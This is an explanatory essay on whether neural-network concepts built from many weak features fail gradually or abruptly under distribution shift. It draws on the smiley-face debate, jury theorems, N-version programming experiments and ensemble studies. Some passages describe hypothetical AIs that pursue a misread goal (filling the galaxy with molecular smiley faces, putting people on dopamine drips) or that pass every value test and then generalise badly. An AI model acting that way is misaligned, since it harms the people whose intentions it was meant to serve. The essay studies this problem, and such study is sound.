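# Do concepts built from many weak features fail gradually or all at once when conditions change?

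## The argument that many weak features protect a concept

An artificial neural network is a computer program in which many simple units pass numbers to one another along adjustable connections. Developers train it on examples instead of writing its rules by hand. A training procedure slightly adjusts the connections whenever an answer is wrong, and after enough examples most answers are right. A network trained to recognise cats detects many properties of a picture, such as whiskers, ear shape and fur texture. Its answer depends on how these add up, and it usually has no single unit for "cat".

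Each of these properties is a feature, meaning something about the input that the network detects and uses as evidence. A weak feature is one that, by itself, predicts the right answer only slightly better than chance or moves the decision only a little. Some writers on AI safety think that a concept built from many weak features is very hard to break. They argue that a few features may mislead the network on an unusual case, but that it would give a badly wrong answer only if a large share of them failed together. Critics reply that this may well happen, because a single change in the world can make them all unreliable.

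The two sides expect different kinds of failure. In graceful failure, error grows in proportion to the damage or to the change in conditions, while in sudden failure, a small further change takes the concept from reliable to badly wrong.

### The classifier of smiling faces

The argument grew out of a dispute over a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. He suggested training fairly simple machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then using what they had learned as the goal of more intelligent machines. In *Magical Categories*, Eliezer Yudkowsky warned that a network that has learned to separate smiling faces from other pictures might also classify a tiny molecular smiley face as a smiling face. A machine with the goal of producing whatever the network classifies that way, and enough power over matter, could then fill the galaxy with molecular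 smiley faces.

Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, thought this absurd. He pointed out that networks can learn to tell a smiley face from a human face, and that the story requires a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to see a difference that any person can see.

Yudkowsky answers that deciding whether a new thing belongs to a concept is much harder than seeing a difference, which a program can do by comparing two pictures pixel by pixel. He imagines a training set with three smiles labelled "yes" and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car labelled "no". Later the network has to classify galaxies, nanofactories and molecular smiley faces. One rule counts the molecular faces as smiles and another excludes them, yet both fit every item in the training set. The number of possible rules is enormous. A black-and-white picture 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there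 are 2^65,536 possible pictures. Every way of sorting all of them into "yes" and "no" is a possible concept, which makes 2^(2^65,536) concepts. Which one the network learns depends on its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some rules over others.

That count shows that training could find the bad rule, but not how likely it is to do so. Almost all of the rules that fit the training set sort the remaining pictures without any pattern, and working networks do not learn those rules. So it was reasonable to ask what sort of system would accept the molecular face.

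The same essay illustrates the danger with a story about tanks. Yudkowsky never found an original source for it and says it may not be true. US Army researchers train a network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. It then sorts 100 new photographs without a mistake. The Pentagon tries it on its own photographs, and it does no better than chance. The researchers' tank photographs had all been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones.

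Cloud cover here is a spurious feature, one that predicts the answer in training but may not do so elsewhere. The move from the researchers' photographs to the Pentagon's is a distribution shift, a difference between a system's training inputs and the inputs it receives later. *Context disaster* illustrates the problem with two barrels. Random draws from Barrel A support a statistical guarantee about further draws from Barrel A, but not about draws from Barrel B. If the barrels are alike, the draws from A may still provide some evidence about B, but how much depends on how the barrels are alike, which can't be determined from those draws.

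### Loosemore's reply

Richard Loosemore's *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014) traces the smiley faces and similar scenarios to an assumption about how the machine works inside. (In the scenario that gives the paper its title, a machine told to maximise human pleasure puts everybody on a dopamine drip.) Loosemore calls the assumed design Canonical Logical AI. Each of its symbols stands for something definite in the world, and logical rules combine the symbols into statements and derive further statements. The machine's goals are also statements of this kind, and it picks actions by calculating expected utility, a number for how desirable each outcome is. The statement about happiness is then what engineers call a single point of failure. If it is faulty, the fault carries through to the action, because nothing else in the machine can overrule it.

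Loosemore's alternative is "swarm relaxation". The elements of such a system need not mean anything individually. Weak constraints link them, each favoring agreement between particular elements, though other constraints can override it. All the elements adjust at the same time, repeatedly, until they settle into a pattern that satisfies as many constraints as possible. People seem to read bad handwriting in roughly this way. A smudge that could be an H or an A looks like an H between T and E and like an A between C and T, and no single rule decides which. Loosemore expects the goals of a swarm system to work the same way, so that every choice depends on a great deal of context.

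The molecular smiley face has a curve and two dots, but no skin, breath or voice. It belongs to nobody, and nothing pleasant has just happened to it. Each absence is weak evidence against calling it a happy person, and together they should outweigh the curve. The essay *Neural Categories* gives a similar toy example with two kinds of made-up object. "Bleggs" are typically blue, egg-shaped and furred, glow in the dark and contain vanadium. "Rubes" are typically red, cube-shaped and smooth, do not glow, and contain palladium. If a blegg is painted red, four of its five properties still point to "blegg". But this example uses only five properties, each of them strong evidence, while Loosemore has in mind very many properties that are each weak evidence.

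A concept built from many weak features is a distributed representation, meaning that the system stores it as a pattern over many units or features that also serve other concepts. On a digital clock, for example, each digit is a pattern over seven bars, each bar helps to form several digits, and no single bar means "four". Anthropic's *Distributed Representations* (2023), a note from the AI company's interpretability researchers, notes that the term covers two ideas. One is composition, in which a network stores a red triangle as "red" together with "triangle". The other is superposition, in which a layer of the network holds more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. The two generalise very differently, and a representation that has more of one tends to have less of the other. Knowing that a concept is distributed therefore tells us little about how it will behave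 in a strange case.

Loosemore's main evidence was the human population. He counted about seven billion people as swarm relaxation systems, and found no logical systems with general, human-level intelligence. A longer version, Loosemore's *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, concedes that nobody had built a complete artificial swarm relaxation system, though parts such as neural networks existed, but still predicts that such systems will be "inherently stable". The count is a fair reminder that minds without a logical core exist, but it is poor evidence that they are stable. People do acquire bizarre convictions and act on them, and nobody has shown that weak constraints keep the rest of us sensible.

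Loosemore spends most of the paper arguing that a superintelligent machine would know its reasoning can fail, so it could not coherently treat its own conclusion as beyond question while everyone around it protested. Critics have replied to that argument. The claim about weak constraints takes up only a few paragraphs, and it became clearer when readers questioned him about it.

### The 2015 exchange

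The longer version appeared on the forum LessWrong, where comments in 2015 went further than the paper. One commenter worried that a machine might have a concept close to the human distinction between giving people a choice and forcing them. The two concepts could match in many cases but differ in one that mattered.

Loosemore answered with an example from translation. Suppose translators meet a verb that seems to mean "cook", since it fits rice, bread, meat and tea. Then they find that the speakers also use it for carving initials on a tree and insist that this is the same concept. Concepts made of many weak constraints will have no such "Gotcha" cases, he said. He argued that when no constraint is strong, the effect of a group of constraints shrinks towards zero as the group gets smaller, as it does with groups of molecules in a gas. He also argued that nobody would have to add a special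 rule that psychological manipulation counts as force. Manipulation involves deception, deception is linked to harm, and harm is linked to unfriendliness, so those links would be enough to classify manipulation correctly.

The commenter restated the argument more plainly: the concept would go wrong only if many constraints went wrong at once, which is unlikely given induction from past cases and some kind of independence among the constraints. But the commenter had little confidence that the errors were not strongly correlated.

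Loosemore agreed that this was the point on which they disagreed, and he conceded that systems of weak constraints come without mathematical guarantees. He defended them by pointing to how well they work, borrowing the AI researcher Yann LeCun's phrase about the "unreasonable effectiveness" of deep learning. On correlation, he said that the constraints have "extreme independence" and that each is fairly small, so a wildly inconsistent belief would be unlikely to survive. He offered no measurement or proof of the independence.

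The commenter also suggested taking a system through a series of changes of context and checking whether its concepts hold up each time. If they did, that would give some confidence about the next change, though the commenter still wanted people to prepare for the concepts failing.

### The argument in numbered steps

Put in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. The concept uses many features.
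2. Each feature has only a small effect on the decision.
3. In new conditions the features' errors are independent: the failure of one says nothing about whether the others fail.
4. So a large error, which would take many failures together, is very unlikely.

The first two steps rule out the failure that Loosemore saw in logical AI, where one bad statement ruins everything. Another participant in the 2015 discussion doubted even that. Molecules in a gas are interchangeable, but the parts of a brain have special jobs, and damage to a small region can make a whole animal behave strangely. The same could hold for a network if some features matter far more than others. Experiments on a particular network can determine whether they do.

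The argument depends mostly on step 3. Suppose each of ten features fails in one strange case out of ten. If the failures are independent, all ten features fail together in one case out of ten billion. If the failures all have a common cause (a single change or hidden factor that makes many features fail together), all ten fail together in one case out of ten, and adding a thousand more features with the same cause would not improve the odds.

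The comparison with a gas supports steps 1 and 2 but not step 3. A few molecules cannot noticeably raise the pressure in a flask, but a flame under the flask can, because it speeds up all of them. The clouds in the tank story are like the flame because they change many properties of the light at once. A network that used forty of these properties (such as the depth of the shadows, the colour of the leaves, and the contrast between trunk and sky), each with a small effect, would have failed on the Pentagon's photographs just as a network that used only one would.

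Loosemore's own account of relaxation is also hard to reconcile with step 3. He describes the elements as adjusting to be as consistent with one another as possible, so their errors are not independent. This usually helps, because neighbouring elements correct a stray one. But a reader who mistakes the first word of a scrawled note may read every later smudge to fit it, and end up with a message that is consistent but wrong. Perhaps Loosemore meant that the constraints are independent sources of evidence, even though the elements they connect are not independent. That would be a better claim, but it would still need support.

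The commenter's word "induction" implies a further condition, that the features remain right more often than wrong in the new conditions. If ten thousand features err independently, each 60 per cent of the time, the majority will be wrong almost every time.

Kaj Sotala, a researcher who had written on AI risk for the institute that Loosemore was criticising, partly agreed with him. At first he could not see the point of Loosemore's paper, because it ascribed to people like him an assumption about AI design that they knew they were not making. In *Maverick Nanny and Danger Theses*, Sotala (2015) came to read it as a point about testing. An AI that discards so much context that it reads "make people happy" as "put people on drips" would have failed much simpler requests long before, for example by writing a sonnet when told to stack two blocks. Sotala accepted this argument and agreed that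 many of the standard thought experiments are misleading for this reason.

He did not accept that passing the tests settles the matter. Values may have many degrees of freedom, he suggested, so an AI could show the right ones in every test and later extend them in a way that most people would reject. He once talked to someone high on the psychopathy spectrum who had believed, until a rather late age, that crying was a social strategy people used to win sympathy. This person was socially successful and charming, and realised that other people were really in pain only when a partner wept in their arms. This is a single anecdote about a human, but it has the structure that critics of step 3 worry about, because a long run of correct judgements about how to behave rested on one mistaken belief that ordinary social life had never exposed.

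### What "graceful" can mean

Three different questions tend to hide behind the word "graceful", and evidence about one of them often passes for evidence about another.

One kind of robustness is resistance to damage, which can be tested by deleting some of a network's units or adding noise to its connections, keeping the inputs the same, and measuring how fast errors increase. The connectionists, who championed neural networks in the 1980s, claimed in 1986 that distributed networks degrade gracefully in this sense, and Loosemore relies on their work when he calls such systems insensitive to noise. Small individual effects clearly help here. But deleting units at random makes the failures independent, and failures outside the experiment need not be independent. The tank network might have kept telling cloudy days from sunny ones after losing a tenth of its units, but that would not have helped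 the Pentagon detect tanks.

When the inputs to an undamaged network change gradually (photographs get darker, say, or accents get stronger), its average accuracy can decline smoothly even if every individual failure is abrupt. If each photograph flips from right to wrong at its own level of darkness, the share of right answers over thousands of photographs falls gradually because the flips happen at different levels.

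Average accuracy is a poor measure of how wrong a system is on a single strange input. A system that handles 999 out of 1,000 strange inputs correctly and gets the last one grotesquely wrong scores 99.9 per cent, and the molecular smiley face is meant to be an example of that last input. Loosemore's claim that there are no "Gotcha" cases is about single inputs, but most of his support for it, the tolerance of noise and the general good sense of human beings, concerns damage or averages.

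Some strange inputs are made on purpose. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong, as when a spammer writes a zero for the letter "o" to slip past a filter. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), a thesis in learning theory, classes the use of such inputs as an evasion attack, which happens at test time, after training has finished. The attacker doesn't need to alter the network, only to find inputs on which its features go wrong together, however rare those inputs are. A powerful machine trying to maximise "smiles" would search in much the same way.

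There is a separate dispute about how much harm a single large error would do. It is related to whether human values are fragile, meaning that losing even one of them would spoil the outcome. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that the harm depends on the AI system's job, and that a system built to follow instructions safely can tolerate far more error in its motivations than one built to pursue long-term goals of its own as hard as it can.

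## How correlated errors defeat a majority of weak signals

Voting theory has a precise version of the idea that many weak signals add up to a strong one. In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet considered a jury that decides a yes-or-no question by majority. He assumed that each juror is right more often than wrong and that, given the true answer, jurors err independently. Under these assumptions, a larger jury is more reliable than a smaller one, and its chance of a wrong verdict approaches zero as it grows.

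The majority's chance of being wrong falls exponentially as voters are added. If each of n voters is independently wrong with probability q, where q is below one half, the majority is wrong with probability at most (4q(1−q))^(n/2). For voters who are wrong 30 per cent of the time, this bound shrinks tenfold with about every 26 voters added. Loosemore hopes for the same effect with features in place of voters, so that no single feature has to be good if there are enough mediocre ones.

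Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, doubt that the independence assumption ever holds in a courtroom. Independence would require the facts of the case to be the last influence that all the votes share, but the jurors have also seen the same witnesses and exhibits. If somebody planted the fingerprints, honest jurors will probably convict whether there are twelve of them or twelve hundred.

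Dietrich, in *Epistemic Democracy With Defensible Premises*, repairs the independence assumption by holding every common cause of the votes fixed, which leaves only the influences private to each juror. But jurors who are usually right may still be wrong about a particular problem with particular evidence. The encyclopedia entry *Jury Theorems* therefore describes rival theorems in which even very large groups can still be wrong.

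### The effective number

Correlation measures how far two detectors' errors go together. It is 0 for independent errors and 1 for errors that always coincide. Suppose that each of n detectors has errors with variance s², and that every pair has correlation r. The variance of their average contains n terms for the single detectors and n(n−1) terms for the pairs, all divided by n²:

(n·s² + n(n−1)·r·s²) / n² = s²(r + (1−r)/n)

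Adding detectors shrinks the (1−r)/n part and leaves r where it was. An average of m independent detectors would have variance s²/m. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number:

m = n / (1 + (n−1)r)

For positive r, this never exceeds 1/r. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand detectors are worth 9.9 independent ones, and a million are worth just under ten. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies the idea to panels of language models acting as judges and reports that nine of them are worth about two independent ones.

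A tiny correlation between errors can make a majority vote much less reliable, even though it has little effect on the variance of an average.

### An example with 101 detectors

If 101 detectors are each wrong on 30 per cent of inputs and their errors are independent, a majority of them is wrong on about one input in 77,000.

Now suppose that 1 per cent of inputs are hard, and that each detector is wrong with probability 0.7 on these and 0.296 on the other 99 per cent. Within each group of inputs, the detectors still err independently. Each detector's overall error rate is still 30 per cent, and the correlation between any two of them is only 0.0077. Distinguishing that correlation from zero using a single pair of detectors would take about 65,000 inputs.

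The majority is almost always wrong on the hard inputs. Its error rate across all inputs is 1.0008 per cent, more than 770 times the rate for independent errors.

The effective number, 57 here, is a poor guide to this. A majority of 57 independent detectors with the same error rate would be wrong on about one input in 1,300. Adding detectors makes the estimate worse. The effective number rises towards 130, and a majority of that many independent detectors would be wrong on roughly one input in a million, but the real majority still fails on one in 100. The formula gets the variance right, but the variance does not show that the errors are concentrated on a few inputs. For this reason, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, doubted that a single correlation coefficient could describe how programs fail together.

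Their analysis also shows what happens as the number of voters grows. Call the chance that a detector is wrong on a particular input the difficulty of that input. As the number of detectors increases, the majority's error goes to 0 on every input with difficulty below one half and to 1 on every input above it. At exactly one half it stays at one half. With finite numbers of detectors the step is not quite vertical:

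| Difficulty of the input | Majority of 101 wrong | Majority of 1,001 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.0013% | practically never |
| 45% | 16% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 70% | 99.9987% | practically always |

So pooling can make failures both rarer and more sudden. As a photograph slowly darkens, for example, each detector's chance of error might rise gradually from 45 to 55 per cent. Someone using one detector would hardly notice, but a majority vote of 1,001 detectors would go from almost always right to almost always wrong.

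A system that reported how its detectors voted would give some warning during a slow change, because the vote would narrow before it flipped. It would give no such warning for an input that is already one of the hard cases. In the example above, about 71 of the 101 detectors are right on an ordinary input and about 71 are wrong on a hard one, so the size of the majority doesn't show which kind of input the system has received.

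All this assumes that some inputs have a difficulty above one half. If the hardest input had a difficulty of 40 per cent, a majority vote would get even that input right given enough detectors, and the weak-feature argument would hold despite a fair amount of correlation. Whether any inputs are above one half depends on the world and on the detectors, and can't be determined from the average error rate.

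### Why separately written programs fail together

Eckhardt and Lee worked on software at NASA, where engineers were interested in N-version programming. In this scheme, separate teams write several programs from one specification, and a computer runs them all and outputs the majority result. The scheme is attractive if the programs fail independently, which seems natural if the teams never talk to one another.

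Eckhardt and Lee showed that isolation is not enough. Let θ(x) be the proportion of all the programs that teams might write which fail on input x. This is the difficulty of x, as before. Now draw two programs at random and separately from that population. On a given input, the chance that both fail is θ(x)². Averaged over all the inputs that arrive in use, the chance that both fail is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

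The first term on the right is what independence predicts, the average failure rate multiplied by itself. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which cannot be negative. It is zero only if every input is equally hard, apart from inputs that never come up. (The correlation in the detector example comes from the same place, since it is Var(θ) divided by 0.3 × 0.7.)

The result sounds paradoxical because the programs' failures are independent on any given input but correlated overall. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, explain it with the example of an aircraft's flight control system. Landing in turbulent wind shear is presumably harder to program for than level flight in calm air. If we learn only that program A has failed, we should suspect that the input was hard, and so that program B probably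 had trouble too, even though the teams that wrote them did not communicate.

The variance term can easily be much larger than the other term. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, work through a toy case with four possible programs and five possible inputs. One input accounts for 99 per cent of use and never causes a failure. The other four are rare, and their difficulties range from 0.1 to 0.7. A randomly chosen program fails on 0.58 per cent of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together about once in 30,000 inputs, but they do so about once in 270.

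Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficult real inputs are, so they invented several distributions of difficulty. In the one they thought most realistic, nearly 99 per cent of inputs cause no failures at all, and the hardest input makes only a tenth of programs fail. Voting among five programs then cuts the failure rate about a hundredfold, compared with more than a hundred-thousandfold if failures were independent. Getting below one failure in a billion takes seventeen programs instead of five. In other distributions, a few inputs make more than half of all programs fail, and adding programs cannot bring the failure rate below a certain level. In one of these, the failure rate is lowest with seven programs and rises when more are added.

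### Deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee's teams all draw from the same population of programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, asked what happens if the teams have to work in different ways, for instance with different programming languages or test methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and the chance that a program from method A and one from method B both fail is

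E[θA·θB] = E[θA]·E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. This happens when the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, and the two programs then fail together less often than they would if they failed independently.

This is the most promising result for defenders of weak features. Fur texture and ear shape are different kinds of evidence, so a network's errors on them should be less correlated than its errors on two features of the same kind. Shaving a cat, for example, should make its fur texture misleading without affecting its ear shape. But a very dark photograph obscures both, so the covariance of the errors depends on how often each kind of difficulty occurs.

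Negative covariance has also been hard to find in real programs. Littlewood and colleagues report one experiment that produced it, using programs in which researchers had planted errors, and they call the case rather contrived. In 2000 Littlewood and his co-authors had already conceded that such an outcome may be unlikely in practice.

Lower correlation does not guarantee a better majority. Littlewood and colleagues point out that mixing methods can make a two-out-of-three vote worse. Suppose three rare kinds of input each make up 1 per cent of use. Programs by method A always fail on the first and second kinds, those by method B on the second and third, and those by method C on the first and third. Every program fails on 2 per cent of inputs, and three programs by method A vote wrongly on the same 2 per cent. If the trio instead has one program from each method, the correlation between its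 members is about half as high, but two of the three fail on each rare kind of input, so the trio votes wrongly on 3 per cent.

### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

By the 1980s engineers were relying on separately written programs. The Airbus A310 used two to control its slats and flaps, and Swedish State Railways used two to control signals around Gothenburg, which turned red if the programs disagreed. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) directly tested the assumption that such programs fail independently.

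Knight and Leveson asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine to write a program that decides, from simulated radar echoes, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and each got a different set so that the tests would not filter out shared mistakes. Twenty-seven programs qualified, nine from Virginia and eighteen from Irvine. Knight and Leveson ran them all on a million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 results for an input differed from those of a carefully checked reference program.

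Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of inputs, including six that never failed. The worst failed 9,656 times. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a 2026 post on the blog Shape of Code, gives 127 as the calculated number if the programs had failed independently.

If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, we would expect fewer than one of the million inputs to make three or more fail at once. Instead, 704 inputs did, including two that made eight programs fail.

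Some of the shared mistakes were easy to understand afterwards. A program can test whether three points lie on a straight line by treating one of them as the corner of an angle and checking whether the angle is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot one of the two cases. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically valid but can give wrong answers in borderline cases when precision is limited. That fault made programs fail together on only eight inputs, so programs with the same mistake do not always fail on the same inputs.

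Voting still greatly reduced failures. The average program failed on about 7 inputs in 10,000, and the average trio on about 4 in 100,000. By my calculation, the average trio would have failed on only about one input in a million if the programs had failed independently. Some trios were also less reliable than some single programs.

### The criticisms and the reply

The result angered some supporters of the method, chiefly Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped to propose it, and several of his former students. They argued that the programs were casual classroom work, that 200 acceptance tests were far too few, and that the task was too small to allow real diversity. They also said their own experiments had produced different results. In one UCLA study, the teams removed 82 faults from six programs before acceptance, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

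Knight and Leveson answer these points in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their programs failed far less often than those in the earlier UCLA experiment that had comparable published figures, though they concede that the UCLA test cases may have been unusually difficult. The 200 tests only decided which programs entered the experiment, and the students had already done their own testing. The UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and theirs to six, but this was partly because the UCLA specification prescribed the algorithms, which left the teams less room to differ.

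Their most important answer about the 82 faults is that the UCLA group had counted identical faults, whereas a vote fails when programs fail on the same input, for whatever reason. Many of the joint failures in Knight and Leveson's own data came from faults that looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs. Likewise, two features can measure quite different properties of a picture and still go wrong on the same pictures.

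A better development process might have removed the shared faults, as the critics argued, but they had not shown that it would. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, later ran the statistical test on 20 programs from four universities and also rejected independence. Both camps had used students and small programs, so neither had much evidence about large industrial systems.

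### Repeats with language models

Language models have made the experiment easy to repeat. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to five coding agents (systems in which a language model writes and runs code by itself). They used 23 underlying models and three programming languages, for a total of 69 attempts, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million inputs, 27 of those 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

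That ratio understates the overlap, because one very bad program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for about three-quarters of the predicted coincidences. Within each language, joint failures were 17 to 155 times as common as predicted. Most of these joint failures came from one mistake in geometry. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can enclose them if they form a long, flat triangle. Programs by different agents in different languages made this mistake and failed on exactly the same inputs.

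The researchers then formed every possible trio from the 48 programs. Voting cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and they conclude that the method is useful despite the correlation. But about 68 per cent of trios never failed, while the rest failed on an average of 416 inputs each, and none on more than 419. A trio with only one faulty program never failed, because the other two outvoted it. When at least two of the three shared the geometry mistake, the majority answer was wrong.

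That evidence comes from a single old specification. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers twelve models, five languages and 224 programming problems, excluding those that were very easy or very hard for the models. On ordinary tests, 66 per cent of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than chance would explain. On edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size, the figure was 72 per cent. Some of that increase is probably an artefact, because each problem had about twice as many edge cases as ordinary tests, and more tests make any overlap easier to detect.

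Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88 to 91 per cent, which was 44 per cent of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently. Changing the model made the most difference, while changing the language made little and rewording the request made almost none. When all five programs came from the same model, voting delivered only 24 per cent of the possible improvement. The features inside one network are more like five programs from one model than like the work of Knight and Leveson's students, because they all come from one training run on one set of data.

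## Two mathematical models of shift with opposite results

Knight and Leveson's programs got the same kind of input throughout the experiment. Under a distribution shift, the inputs change, and the effect on a classifier depends on whether its features lose their value separately or together. Two groups of researchers have analyzed this in simple mathematical models. In one model, a classifier that uses many unreliable features still works after a severe shift. In the other, a shift that is barely noticeable in any single feature makes a nearly perfect classifier wrong almost every time. Both results are mathematically sound, and they differ because the models make different assumptions about how the features change.

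### Spurious features that break separately

In *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) try to explain why averaging several models often works better in new conditions than using any one of them. This is puzzling if every model relies on spurious features, because averaging does not remove those features.

Their illustration is a program that sorts pictures of camels, cows and dogs. The animal's shape is a reliable feature in any setting, but the background and the fur are spurious. In the training pictures, camels have brown fur and stand on sand, cows have dotted fur and stand on grass, and dogs have black fur and stand on a floor. One model uses shape and background, and another uses shape and fur. Suppose both are given a picture of a brown dog on grass. The first model scores "dog" at 0.4 and "cow" at 0.6 because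 of the grass. The second scores "dog" at 0.4 and "camel" at 0.6 because of the fur. Both models are wrong, but averaging their scores gives the right answer, with 0.4 for "dog" and 0.3 for each of the others.

The average is right only if the two errors point to different animals. If the brown dog stands on sand instead, its background and fur both indicate a camel, and the average is wrong too.

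The mathematical version has ten features, four of them reliable and six spurious. Each of two models uses two reliable features and three spurious ones, and each feature adds one point to the class it indicates. In training, all the features indicate the right class. After the shift, each spurious feature independently loses its connection to the right class with probability p, and then indicates one of the three classes at random, possibly the right one. At p = 0.9, a spurious feature indicates the right class 40 per cent of the time and each wrong class 30 per cent of the time.

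A single model starts with two points for the right class from its reliable features. It fails if all three spurious features agree on the same wrong class, which has probability 2(p/3)³. If two agree on one wrong class and the third indicates the other, the score is a 2–2 tie. This has probability 6(p/3)³, and the model gets half of those cases right. Its accuracy is therefore

1 − 2(p/3)³ − 3(p/3)³ = 1 − 5p³/27

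or 86.5 per cent at p = 0.9. The paper's main text prints 1 − p³/9, which would be 91.9 per cent, but its appendix derives the formula above and its simulation gives 86.6 per cent.

The combined model has four points for the right class, so at least four of the six spurious features have to agree on one wrong class even to force a tie. Counting ties in the same way gives an accuracy of

1 − 2p⁵/81 − 17p⁶/729

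which is 97.3 per cent at p = 0.9. This is a striking result for defenders of weak features. More than half of the spurious features are wrong on average, and the classifier still almost always gets the answer right.

The 97.3 per cent figure needs two qualifications. First, it is an average over environments. In this theory, the random draw is made once for each new environment, not for each picture, so if the background stops indicating dogs in one environment, it stops for all the dogs there. For any one class, the classifier makes almost no errors in about 95.6 per cent of environments, is right about half the time in 3.4 per cent, and gets nearly every example wrong in the remaining 1 per cent. So even in this theory, when the classifier fails on a class, it usually fails on a large share of the examples.

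The other is that combining the models doubles the number of reliable features as well as the number of spurious ones. If a model instead keeps its two reliable features and goes from three spurious features to six, its accuracy at p = 0.9 falls from 86.5 to 80.6 per cent, because six mostly wrong features can outweigh two right ones more easily than three can. By the paper's approximate formula for larger numbers, accuracy keeps falling until there are about 20 spurious features, and it takes roughly 130 to get back to the accuracy of three. A model with no spurious features would always be right. So the paper's case for diversity is that many spurious features can be better than a few, given that training will pick some up anyway.

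### One draw for all six features

The result also depends on the six draws being separate. Lin and colleagues do not work out the ten-feature example without that condition. If all six spurious features share a single draw, so that when one indicates "cow" they all do, each feature taken alone behaves exactly as before, still failing 60 per cent of the time at p = 0.9.

If the shared draw lands on a wrong class, that class gets six points and the right class gets four. The classifier is right only when the draw lands on the right class, so its accuracy is

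1 − 2p/3

or 40 per cent at p = 0.9, down from 97.3. Each of the single models also scores 40 per cent, so combining them gains nothing. Nor would it help to add more spurious features that share the draw. Protection would have to come from the reliable features, and there would have to be more than six of them.

| p | Combined model, separate draws | Combined model, one shared draw |
|---|---|---|
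| 0.3 | 99.99% | 80% |
| 0.6 | 99.7% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 97.3% | 40% |

### Coloured digits and averaged photo classifiers

The same paper has an experiment that comes close to this comparison. Lin and colleagues made a dataset called MultiColorMNIST by adding 32 patches of colour to each picture in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In training, the colour of every patch identifies the digit. For a 5, for example, the first patch might always be white and the second always yellow. In testing, each patch independently has probability p of taking one of ten colours at random instead. In a second dataset, SingleColorMNIST, all 32 patches in a picture have the same colour, so they are all randomised together or not at all.

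They trained pairs of small networks that differed only in their random starting values, and repeated this with 20 sets of starting values. The table shows the average accuracy of a single network and the accuracy of a pair with its outputs summed.

| p | One network, separate patches | Two networks, separate patches | One network, identical patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100% | 100% | 91.1% |
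| 0.20 | 100% | 100% | 82.4% |
| 0.30 | 99.9% | 100% | 73.0% |
| 0.40 | 99.2% | 99.8% | 64.1% |
| 0.50 | 96.0% | 98.1% | 54.9% |
| 0.60 | 87.4% | 92.3% | 46.0% |
| 0.70 | 71.4% | 78.6% | 37.5% |
| 0.75 | 60.4% | 67.6% | 32.6% |
| 0.80 | 48.9% | 55.3% | 28.0% |
| 0.85 | 37.3% | 42.3% | 23.3% |
| 0.90 | 26.3% | 29.3% | 19.4% |

With identical patches, adding a second network changed accuracy by only about a tenth of a percentage point, and sixteen networks did no better than one. With separate patches, sixteen networks raised accuracy at p = 0.7 from about 72 to 87 per cent.

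The figures for identical patches are almost exactly 1 − 0.9p, the score of a network that uses the colour and ignores the digit. The shape of the digit remained reliable in every picture, but these networks hardly used it. We therefore can't assume that a trained network will use reliable features like those that keep the classifier from failing in the ten-feature example.

Accuracy also falls differently in the two datasets. With identical patches, it declines in a straight line, which looks gradual on a chart, but all 32 patches are wrong at once in each failure. With separate patches, accuracy barely changes until p = 0.4 and then drops by more than 70 points, so independence makes the failure later but steeper.

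The networks with separate patches also did much worse than the patches would allow. At p = 0.7, choosing the digit that the most patches indicate would be right more than 95 per cent of the time, by a rough calculation, but a single network was right only 71 per cent of the time. This seems to be because each network relied on only some of the patches available to it.

For a more realistic test, Lin and colleagues use CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match pictures with captions, and ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. An existing method called WiSE-FT trains CLIP further on ImageNet, then averages the connection strengths of the original and retrained models. The team compares the original, retrained and averaged models on ImageNet and on five variants of it, which include sketches, artistic renditions, objects in unusual poses and photographs that had fooled an earlier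 network.

| Model | ImageNet | Average of five variants |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 68.3% | 58.1% |
| Retrained on ImageNet | 81.3% | 53.8% |
| Average of the two | 81.7% | 63.0% |

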